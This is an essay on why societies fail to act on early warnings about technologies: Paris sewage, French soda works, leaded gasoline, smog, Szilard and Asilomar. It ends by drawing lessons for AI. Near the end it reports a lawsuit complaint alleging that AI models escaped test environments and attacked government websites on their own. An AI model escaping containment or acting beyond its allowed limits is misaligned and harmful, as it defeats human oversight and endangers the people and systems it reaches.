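In 1833 the contractor who ran Paris's sewage dump at Bondy had more liquid than he could get rid of. He wanted to sell the solid matter to farmers, so he drilled a well about seventy metres deep, below the water that Parisians drank, to dispose of the liquid. He poured in 200 cubic metres on the first day. When the Prefect of Police heard of it, he ordered the well closed at once, because cholera had struck the city the year before and he feared for the drinking water.

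Experts from the city's health council tried to reassure the prefect that the deep water flowed like a torrent and would carry the filth far away, and that 40,000 cubic metres of diluted urine a year could do no harm. Fressoz calls their geological evidence doubtful, and it is not clear whether they persuaded him. The prefect had acted in time, on a suspicion, about twenty years before John Snow traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump.

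People have often had similar faith in rivers and the air. Francis Patterson expected the lead from gasoline to settle harmlessly in the Hudson, and Ford's press office told Hahn in 1953 that exhaust soon dissipated. The belief is sometimes correct, since the Holland Tunnel's fans work by dilution. But its safety depends partly on how long the substance lasts. If a source emits *E* tonnes a year and the average molecule survives for τ years, the amount in the environment eventually levels off at

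M = E × τ

Carbon monoxide lasts about two months in the open air, so steady emissions of one tonne a year keep about 0.17 tonnes in the air. Freon 12 lasts about a century, so the same emissions would build up to about 100 tonnes. Lead does not break down at all. Smog is another exception, because exhaust makes ozone only after it has mixed with a lot of air.

Here better knowledge would have helped a great deal, because the belief was a factual mistake that measurements could correct.

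### Who has to prove what

Huzar thought scientists should have to show that digging a canal, opening a mine or clearing a forest was perfectly harmless before work began, but French courts usually put the burden of proof on the injured. In May 1842 a locomotive's axle broke on the line between Paris and Versailles, causing France's first railway disaster. Prosecutors charged the company and its officers with manslaughter, but the experts disagreed about why good new iron had snapped. Without an agreed cause, the court could not establish guilt, and the victims got no compensation.

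A simple calculation shows how much depends on the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *D* the damage it will do if it is, and *B* the benefit of selling it now. Selling it is worthwhile on average only while *B* is greater than *p* × *D*, so a cautious government would stop it when

p > B ÷ D

If a product's damage would be twenty times its benefit, it is worth stopping once the probability of harm exceeds 5 percent. Kehoe argued that leaded gasoline should stay on sale until someone demonstrated a danger to the public, which puts the threshold close to 100 percent. A society that follows his rule can learn a great deal about a danger as the probability rises past 5 percent and still do nothing. Beck noted that defenders of a product could always call the evidence "unproven" and ask for more research.

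Putting the whole burden of proof on the innovator can do just as much harm. In 1802 Marcus Herz, a Berlin doctor, objected that two years' experience of smallpox vaccination was far too little. He wanted doctors to stop, spend eight or ten years watching the people they had already vaccinated, and vaccinate everyone only if the method still looked safe after a generation. By a common estimate, smallpox was then killing about 400,000 Europeans a year, so the delay could have led to millions of deaths.

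Requiring companies to show that a product is safe before selling it has also worked well. The United States applied this rule to new drugs from 1938. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the company's evidence inadequate. She did not know that it caused birth defects, which doctors discovered the following year, after it had injured thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey knew less about the danger of thalidomide than Henderson had known about lead in 1925, but she could insist on proof of safety, a power the Surgeon General did not have over gasoline.

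### Research under the maker's control

The members of the Paris health council were supposed to judge factories impartially. Le Roux (2011), a historian of pollution, finds that most of them were pharmacists or chemists with ties to industry, especially soda making. Some of the academicians who vouched for the giant gasholder had helped develop gas lighting and had a financial interest in it. These men were often the best-qualified people available, so it was hard to do without them.

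Fressoz describes an alternative in the civil courts, where people suing a factory could choose their own experts, attend the experiments and suggest other ways of measuring the pollution. The courts often imposed heavy damages on factories that the official hygienists had approved. This suggests that the choice of investigator affected what came to light, though the comparison is imperfect because a judge valuing a farmer's dead olive trees had an easier question than an official deciding whether a factory was safe.

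Research funded by manufacturers does not always favor them. The Air Pollution Foundation, which had manufacturers' funding, blamed car exhaust for smog. Such funding is a bigger problem when the manufacturer can also decide what to publish, as General Motors could with the Bureau of Mines study of leaded exhaust. More research on those terms would have added little to what the public knew. DuPont and 3M already had much of the important evidence about PFAS in their files, and publishing it would have been more useful than another confidential study.

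### Competition between firms

Competition is a plausible reason for firms to ignore a harm they knew about, but there is less direct evidence for it than for the other obstacles. If only one soda maker had installed condensers, his soda would have cost more than his rivals'. One Rouen manufacturer, waiting for his permit, reminded the prefect that he knew "the price of time" in manufacturing. This shows that he was in a hurry to earn money, but not that he feared a competitor.

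Competition between places is easier to document. Beck reprints a 1984 report from the magazine *Der Spiegel* on Cubatão, an industrial town in Brazil where acid rain ate through the iron roofs. The military government had invited foreign companies to make polluting products there, and in 1972 the planning minister boasted that Brazil could still "import pollution".

An antitrust suit in 1969 accused the car companies of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. Even without such an agreement, few customers would have paid extra for a cleaner car, and telling managers more about the harm would not have changed that. A rule that applied to every firm would have removed this obstacle, because no firm could then have undercut the others by selling dirtier cars.

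### Rules that nobody enforced

Rouen already had regulations against foul workshops when the soda makers arrived. The police commissioner of Saint-Sever wrote up the offences, then asked whether the prefect's new measures excused the mayor from applying the old rules. New York's 1910 ban on car smoke likewise produced no arrests in its first three months.

Beck thought an unenforceable rule could be worse than none. He described chemical plant managers in poor countries who issued strict safety instructions, knowing that farm workers who could not read or afford protective clothing would never follow them. When someone died, the company could blame the victim. In Cubatão the authorities set up an emissions meter, but it failed in 1977 after a year and a half, apparently because of the pollution. The fines were a few thousand dollars, and the companies ignored them.

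France enforced its rules on steam boilers much better. In the early nineteenth century, boilers sometimes exploded while their pressure was falling, and scientists did not know why. From the 1820s, the state's mining engineers kept a register of boilers, inspected each one every year and investigated every explosion in detail. A central commission collected the reports, and scientists used experiments on hot steam to improve the rules. Fressoz does not say how many lives this saved, but it shows that officials could regulate a machine before they fully understood it, and learn from the inspections.

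More knowledge of the general danger would have made no difference in New York or Cubatão, where everyone could see the smoke. Officials needed routine measurements of emissions from particular offenders, and penalties large enough to deter them.

### Money already spent

Soda manufacturers needed lead chambers to make sulphuric acid. Each was a room lined with about five tonnes of lead and cost around 30,000 francs. Chaptal's works near Marseille had a capital of 1.2 million francs. The chambers corroded even when idle. "Rest is synonymous with destruction", the Marseille manufacturers wrote in 1824. When farmers asked them to stop production while crops were ripening, the manufacturers refused.

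Switching to a cleaner process can cost much more after a factory is built. Suppose a dirty process costs 20 francs a unit for the buildings and 30 to run, and a clean one costs 20 and 35. Someone who has not built anything yet can choose the clean process for an extra 5 francs a unit. Someone who has already built the dirty works can't recover the 20 francs, so he compares 30 francs for carrying on with 55 for starting again. Switching would cost him 25 francs a unit, five times as much, although the harm and the technology are the same.

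This is Collingridge's dilemma in terms of money, so early knowledge is worth far more than late knowledge. Yet debate about a technology starts only after "the first complaints or accidents", when it is already in place, according to a passage from *Happy Apocalypse* in Gralla's *Book Review*. Fressoz said in *Beyond “Transitionism”*, an April 2026 interview by Cambise, François-Mansuy and Valpione, that the same difficulty now affects climate policy. Manufacturers have made steel in much the same way for 150 years, and knowing about carbon dioxide does not give them a cheap replacement.

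### When polluting cost more than preventing it

The planners of the Holland Tunnel avoided most of these obstacles by dealing with the exhaust before they built anything. People living near the soda works in the south of France had a harder task because the factories were already running.

Seven soda makers had settled in Septêmes, near Marseille, where their acid fumes ruined vineyards and olive groves for miles around. In 1816 farmers threatened to burn the factories down. The prefect jailed the leaders and posted guards, so the farmers and landowners went to court. Lawyers advanced the fees to small farmers in return for a share of the damages. By the 1820s about a tenth of the expert reports in Marseille's civil courts concerned damage from factories.

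The neighbours first used parish registers to argue that the fumes were raising the death rate, but the link was too uncertain for a court. Claims over the ruined landscape were more successful. In 1826 the appeal court at Aix accepted that landowners deserved compensation for having to live in it, as well as for their lost crops. A large landowner could then receive up to 80,000 francs, more than the price of two lead chambers, plus further payments every year. Some claimants also asked for so many chemical tests that a manufacturer had to pay 1,000 francs for an expert's report that awarded the claimants only a few francs.

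Manufacturers now had a reason to look for a remedy. Well-known engineers came from Paris and failed to find one. A local soda maker named Rougier succeeded by digging tunnels half a mile long through the chalk hills, so that the rock absorbed the acid on its way out. The acid ate away the tunnels, so he had to rebuild them every two years. The scheme was expensive, and it lasted only as long as the neighbours kept suing. In towns where people sued less often, or where judges did not accept the argument about landscape, soda makers went on releasing the gas.

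## What does this history say about foresight in new technologies, AI included?

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published an article on why actions have consequences that nobody anticipated. He gave five causes. People may lack the knowledge. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want one result so urgently that they never consider the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel that their values oblige them to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction may fail because people hear it and change what they do. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had helped persuade them to organise, which made the forecast less accurate.

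The car's history has an example of each of Merton's causes. Ignorance explains why Benz did not foresee photochemical smog. Arrhenius was in error when he assumed that the world would go on burning coal at the 1890s rate. In March 1923 Midgley was working out the profits from leaded gasoline, three months after admitting that he had no experimental data on its dangers. Hayhurst, a health official who agreed privately that lead did not belong in the body, put progress first. The engineers of the Holland Tunnel predicted that exhaust would poison drivers, and prevented this by installing 84 fans.

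The popular claim mentions only ignorance. People with an urgent interest could often have learned of the harm by asking. Merton did not think failing to ask was always careless, since a person who investigated every possible consequence would have no time left to act. But Midgley and Hayhurst had already heard the warnings, so they don't fit easily into a theory of *unanticipated* consequences. Merton explained why people fail to look for harm, but he had less to say about people who know of the warnings and proceed anyway.

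He also warned that people misreport their intentions afterwards, giving the example of a rider who fell off his horse and said he had only been dismounting. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit is tempted to do the opposite and say he did not foresee the harm.

### Collingridge's dilemma, one harm at a time

David Collingridge used the car as an example in *The Social Control of Technology*, the 1980 book that set out his dilemma. He wrote that an early British royal commission had thought dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with cars. John Burns had forwarded the complaints from Cheshire to this commission. In Collingridge's view, it could only deal with a harm that people already recognised, and nobody could have predicted the worse ones with enough certainty to justify controls.

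The dilemma fits some of the car's harms much better than others.

| Harm | When people learned of it | The state of the technology | Does the dilemma fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell and smoke | By 1895 | Gasoline cars had only 22 percent of American sales four years later | No |
| Carbon monoxide from engines | By 1910 | Almost 500,000 American motor vehicles | Partly |
| Lead | 1922 | Leaded gasoline was not yet on sale | No |
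| Photochemical smog | About 1950 | 2 million cars in Los Angeles County by 1953 | Yes |
| Global warming, as a danger | 1950s | About 50 million American cars | Yes |

Lead is the clearest exception. Clark's warning reached the government before leaded fuel went on sale, when stopping it would have cost very little. The government had the information, but the Surgeon General lacked the legal power to act on it.

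A defender of Collingridge could reply that Clark knew the kind of harm but not its size, which Edsall thought only long observation could show. That is fair, but it makes the dilemma very hard to refute, because someone can always say the evidence was not yet good enough.

Collingridge distrusted forecasts. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could easily change, and to watch closely enough to catch mistakes early. By that standard, lead was a poor choice even for someone who doubted that it was dangerous, because it stays in soil and bone long after sales stop.

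### Warnings that came true

Anyone who searches old papers for warnings already knows which ones came true. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about one third, while those he had told that the British won put it at more than half. He found the same kind of shift when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

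Even a historian without this bias could overlook failed predictions. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article for professional futurists, describes the forecaster who complains that he predicted something and nobody listened, but leaves out the dozens of predictions that failed. Historians can accidentally make the same omission if they start from a disaster and look backwards for warnings.

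Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 1,000 new technologies turn out to be seriously harmful. Critics warn about 16 of those 20, and also about 300 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies the disasters finds that critics foresaw 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. A minister who receives a new warning should think very differently, because the share of warnings that are right is

16 ÷ (16 + 300) ≈ 5 percent

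Both figures are correct. The history of cars, asbestos and DDT is evidence about the first, but people often treat it as evidence about the second. People can also remember a warning as more accurate than it was. Modern readers like to quote what Eugène Huzar wrote about carbon dioxide, but they seldom mention his fear that coal mining would tilt the Earth.

Successful warnings cause the opposite mistake, which is to think the precaution was unnecessary. A driver who has never heard of the Yale experiments might think the Holland Tunnel's fans were an expensive precaution against something that never happened.

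### Judging old forecasts by what people knew

In the 1970s some American scholars tried a method called retrospective technology assessment. Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new inventions, and the scholars wanted to know whether such advice could have been useful in the past. They imagined an analyst at some past date who had only the information available then, and compared what the analyst could have predicted with what happened. Joel Tarr, the historian of city horses, edited a collection of these studies in 1977.

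Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the method to the telephone in a book published in 1983. He and his team collected forecasts made since the telephone's invention in 1876. Some were very good. In 1878, when many customers still used telephones in isolated pairs, Alexander Graham Bell described to British investors a network of wires running from houses and shops to a central office. Pool thought the good forecasts succeeded largely because the forecasters considered the technology and the market together.

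An analyst of 1910 could have tried something similar with cars. American motor vehicles had increased from about 8,000 to almost 500,000 in ten years, which is a growth rate of

(500,000 ÷ 8,000)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 51 percent a year

At that rate there would have been about 31 million by 1920. There were actually about 9 million, and the country did not reach 31 million until the end of the 1930s. So an analyst using this crude extrapolation would have foreseen that cars would soon number in the millions, but would have overestimated how many. Pedro Salom and *Engineering News* had the means to expect far more exhaust than they wrote about.

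Forecasting the effects of so many cars was harder. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists in a subject did no better than other people. This supports Suleyman and Mokyr more than most of the evidence about cars does. It also fits the enthusiasts of 1908, who correctly predicted that cars would replace horses but were wrong about the effect on the air.

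Some subjects are easier to forecast than others. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* scores 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. More than half of the 100 had failed by the end of the century, but about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were right. The article suggests that the steady improvement of computer chips may have made that field more predictable. If so, people might predict AI's growing abilities fairly well and still misjudge its effects on society.

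### Counting false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a well-known collection that includes Gee and Greenberg's chapter on asbestos. In every case in the collection, people had a warning and failed to act, so it cannot show how often acting on a warning is a mistake. The editors invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, but judged none of them suitable.

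In the second volume, from 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They returned to a count first published in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused a government of regulating a harmless activity. A case counted as a false alarm only if officials had taken measures against the suspected risk and science had since shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

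Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. About a third involved real risks, such as acid rain, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases in which critics had looked at only one of several dangers. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms was misplaced.

The four were warning labels on saccharin, the long American reluctance to allow food irradiation, a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, and the swine flu programme of 1976. The corn decision had little to do with fear of a technology. The swine flu programme began after twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill and one died. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had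 proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which is the kind of reversible decision Collingridge favoured. Others feared that people would die before the doses reached them.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the count was biased because the study labelled risks as real without evidence of actual harm. He objected, for example, that it treated deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements. He wrote that one would find few false alarms with such criteria even if there were many.

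The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. The 88 came mostly from a few critics of regulation, so the result of 4 in 88 measures how often those critics were right. Measuring how often precaution goes wrong would require a list of precautionary rules chosen without regard to controversy. The comparison with missed warnings has the same weakness, because the Agency deliberately collected missed warnings for its volumes.

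The sociologist Allan Mazur counted something different, the valid warnings in 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, and got a very different answer. An earlier researcher had listed the controversies before anyone knew how they would end. In his book, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews, Mazur found that 18 of the warnings (58 percent) were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, the true share for similar controversies could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 75 percent.

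Both counts can be right, because Mazur counted alarms while Hansen and Tickner counted regulations. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, but no government restricted the vaccine, so it could not be among Hansen and Tickner's four. Officials seem to have ignored many of the mistaken warnings. Still, Mazur notes that acting on a false warning wastes money, frightens people and makes them less likely to believe regulators next time.

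Mazur also found that valid warnings usually differed from false ones from the start. They came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and more often when the news was not already full of other scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. By these criteria, a newspaper reader should have taken Henderson at Yale and Haagen-Smit in Pasadena seriously, and both were right about the danger. But the same reader would have had less reason to trust Salom, who sold electric cars, or Rachel Carson, who had some scientific training but was writing as a journalist.

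### Suleyman's argument for containment

Suleyman argues that people need the power to stop a technology because its effects spread through "chains of causality beyond any individual's comprehension". His examples of inventions backfiring include opioids, antibiotics and debris in orbit.

The conclusion could be right even though the car is a poor example of the premise. If people had no idea what harm to expect, they would need at least some early signs to know when to use their power to stop it.

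Suleyman could make a better argument from leaded gasoline than the one he makes. Cumming already knew about the danger in 1925, so a power of containment would have been useful to him. CFCs are closer to what Suleyman describes, since nobody foresaw the damage, and governments agreed to limit the gases 13 years after chemists discovered the damage.

Mitcham and Fuchs, reviewing Suleyman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, object to his remedy of containment. They point out that about three quarters of the book argues that containment is impossible, before Suleyman lists ten steps towards it, including an "Apollo program" for AI safety. The reviewers borrow a distinction from the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not get people out of its ghettos. Landing on the moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear end, whereas an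 international safety programme would have to reconcile people who want different things. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI projects everywhere.

The lead phase-out partly supports them. After regulators had decided what to do, the United States took more than twenty years to remove lead from gasoline, and the rest of the world took until 2021, even though everyone agreed on what lead was and how to measure it.

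### Companies that announce the danger

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The complaint cites remarks by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that AI could destroy civilisation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

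The nonprofits suing AI companies to freeze new models could quote the companies' leaders in their complaint. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that some of those leaders have supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. Nobody could have written such a complaint about cars in 1908. Historians had to search government archives for Clark's letter about lead, and Robert Bilott had to sue DuPont to see what its toxicologists had written about PFAS.

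Such statements show that the companies have thought about a kind of harm, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is. A chief executive may gain from describing his product as powerful enough to end civilisation, since investors could take that as a sign of its value. However, the statements have now become evidence against the companies in court. This makes them more believable, like H. Ward Leonard's admission that his own gasoline cars smelled worst, because people seldom invent faults that could harm them.

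The complaint also describes harm that has already happened, including models that escaped from test environments and attacked government websites on their own. It relies on California's law against unfair business practices and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, the same legal idea that cities once used against smoke. The judge who dismissed California's nuisance claim against the carmakers left the problem to Congress and the president, and the AI companies may well ask the court to do the same.

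Florida had sued OpenAI earlier, in June 2026, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Ethyl Corporation also suspended its product under pressure, in May 1925, and resumed sales the next year after one short study. It therefore matters who decides that a pause can end, and on what evidence.

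### Szilard's patent

Katja Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, looked for people who had acted early against a danger from a new technology. Drawing partly on a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, she listed six features that might make AI safety work unlikely to succeed: the danger is new, it is complicated, few leading scientists worry about it, the remedies have little other use, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and people are acting fifteen years or more ahead. If earlier efforts with these features had succeeded, there would be less reason for pessimism about AI safety work.

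One of her cases was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, more than four years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) reports that the War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after Szilard told it that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

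Szilard was right about the kind of danger and its scale, but had most of the mechanism wrong. His patent described neutrons passing back and forth between carbon and beryllium, sometimes in pairs. The device would not have worked, so a naval officer in 1936 would have had sensible reasons to think Szilard a crank. Arrhenius, by contrast, had the mechanism largely right but greatly underestimated the scale.

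MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study, says that it is unclear whether Szilard wanted the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, and that the patent did neither. He had more success after the discovery of fission. Fearing a German bomb, he persuaded many physicists in 1939 and 1940 not to publish their results.

The most sensitive result was the number of neutrons that a splitting atom releases. If each split causes *k* more, then after *n* steps the number of atoms splitting is

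kⁿ

If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction dies out. If each causes two, eighty steps are enough to split about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on this subject, and several governments started weapons programmes after reading it. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* notes that physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year after the first attempt.

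According to MIRI's summary, Szilard probably slowed the German project, but it was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. He and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939 and urged him to pursue the weapon. This led to a committee, but apparently not to the later rush to build the bomb. Szilard foresaw more than almost anyone else in the history of technology, but his foresight gave him very little control over what happened.

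### Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but gave up the experiment after another scientist warned of the danger. The next year a new method made it possible to combine DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

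Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) finds that everyone kept to the voluntary moratorium. The conference replaced it with rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and banned a few altogether. Even companies followed the rules, though they were not legally required to. Scientists relaxed the rules as they learned that the feared dangers were close to non-existent.

By Mazur's way of counting, Asilomar was probably a false alarm. But even a small chance of a new epidemic could justify a delay of some months, and Grace found no strong argument that should have reassured the organisers at the time. The rules also improved safety in laboratories where newcomers had been handling microbes carelessly.

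Asilomar is less encouraging for people who want to act decades ahead. The scientists worried about experiments they could already do, and left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans out of their discussions. They also had advantages that the critics of leaded gasoline lacked. They did the experiments themselves, and many of them depended on the same public funding body, which could make the rules a condition of its grants.

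### Where the comparison with cars fails

Ord (2022), writing about what AI researchers might learn from the atomic bomb, compares such a history to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can suggest what to look out for but is not a map. The same caution applies to the car, which differs from AI in several ways.

Exhaust does its harm gradually, so a city that halves its emissions avoids much of the damage. American children's blood lead fell within a few years of the cuts in leaded gasoline. Grace imagines a laboratory organism that escapes about once a month, and better precautions that halve the rate. The precautions prevent half the illness if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by a month on average. Some of the harms that AI developers describe are like the second case. The car's history offers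 little guidance on them, because with cars people could always try again.

A chemist could also work out from the formula of gasoline what a perfect engine would emit, decades before anyone knew why it mattered, but nobody can calculate what a general-purpose AI model will do in the same way. Its developers have to test it, and if the complaint in San Francisco is right, some models have got out of the tests. Suleyman says that a technology with so many uses is also much harder to contain than one with a single purpose.

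The public argument about AI has also started far earlier in the technology's life. California's exhaust controls took effect 80 years after Benz's patent, while the nonprofits sued less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But nobody can yet check the warnings about AI against what happened, as historians can with the warnings about leaded gasoline.
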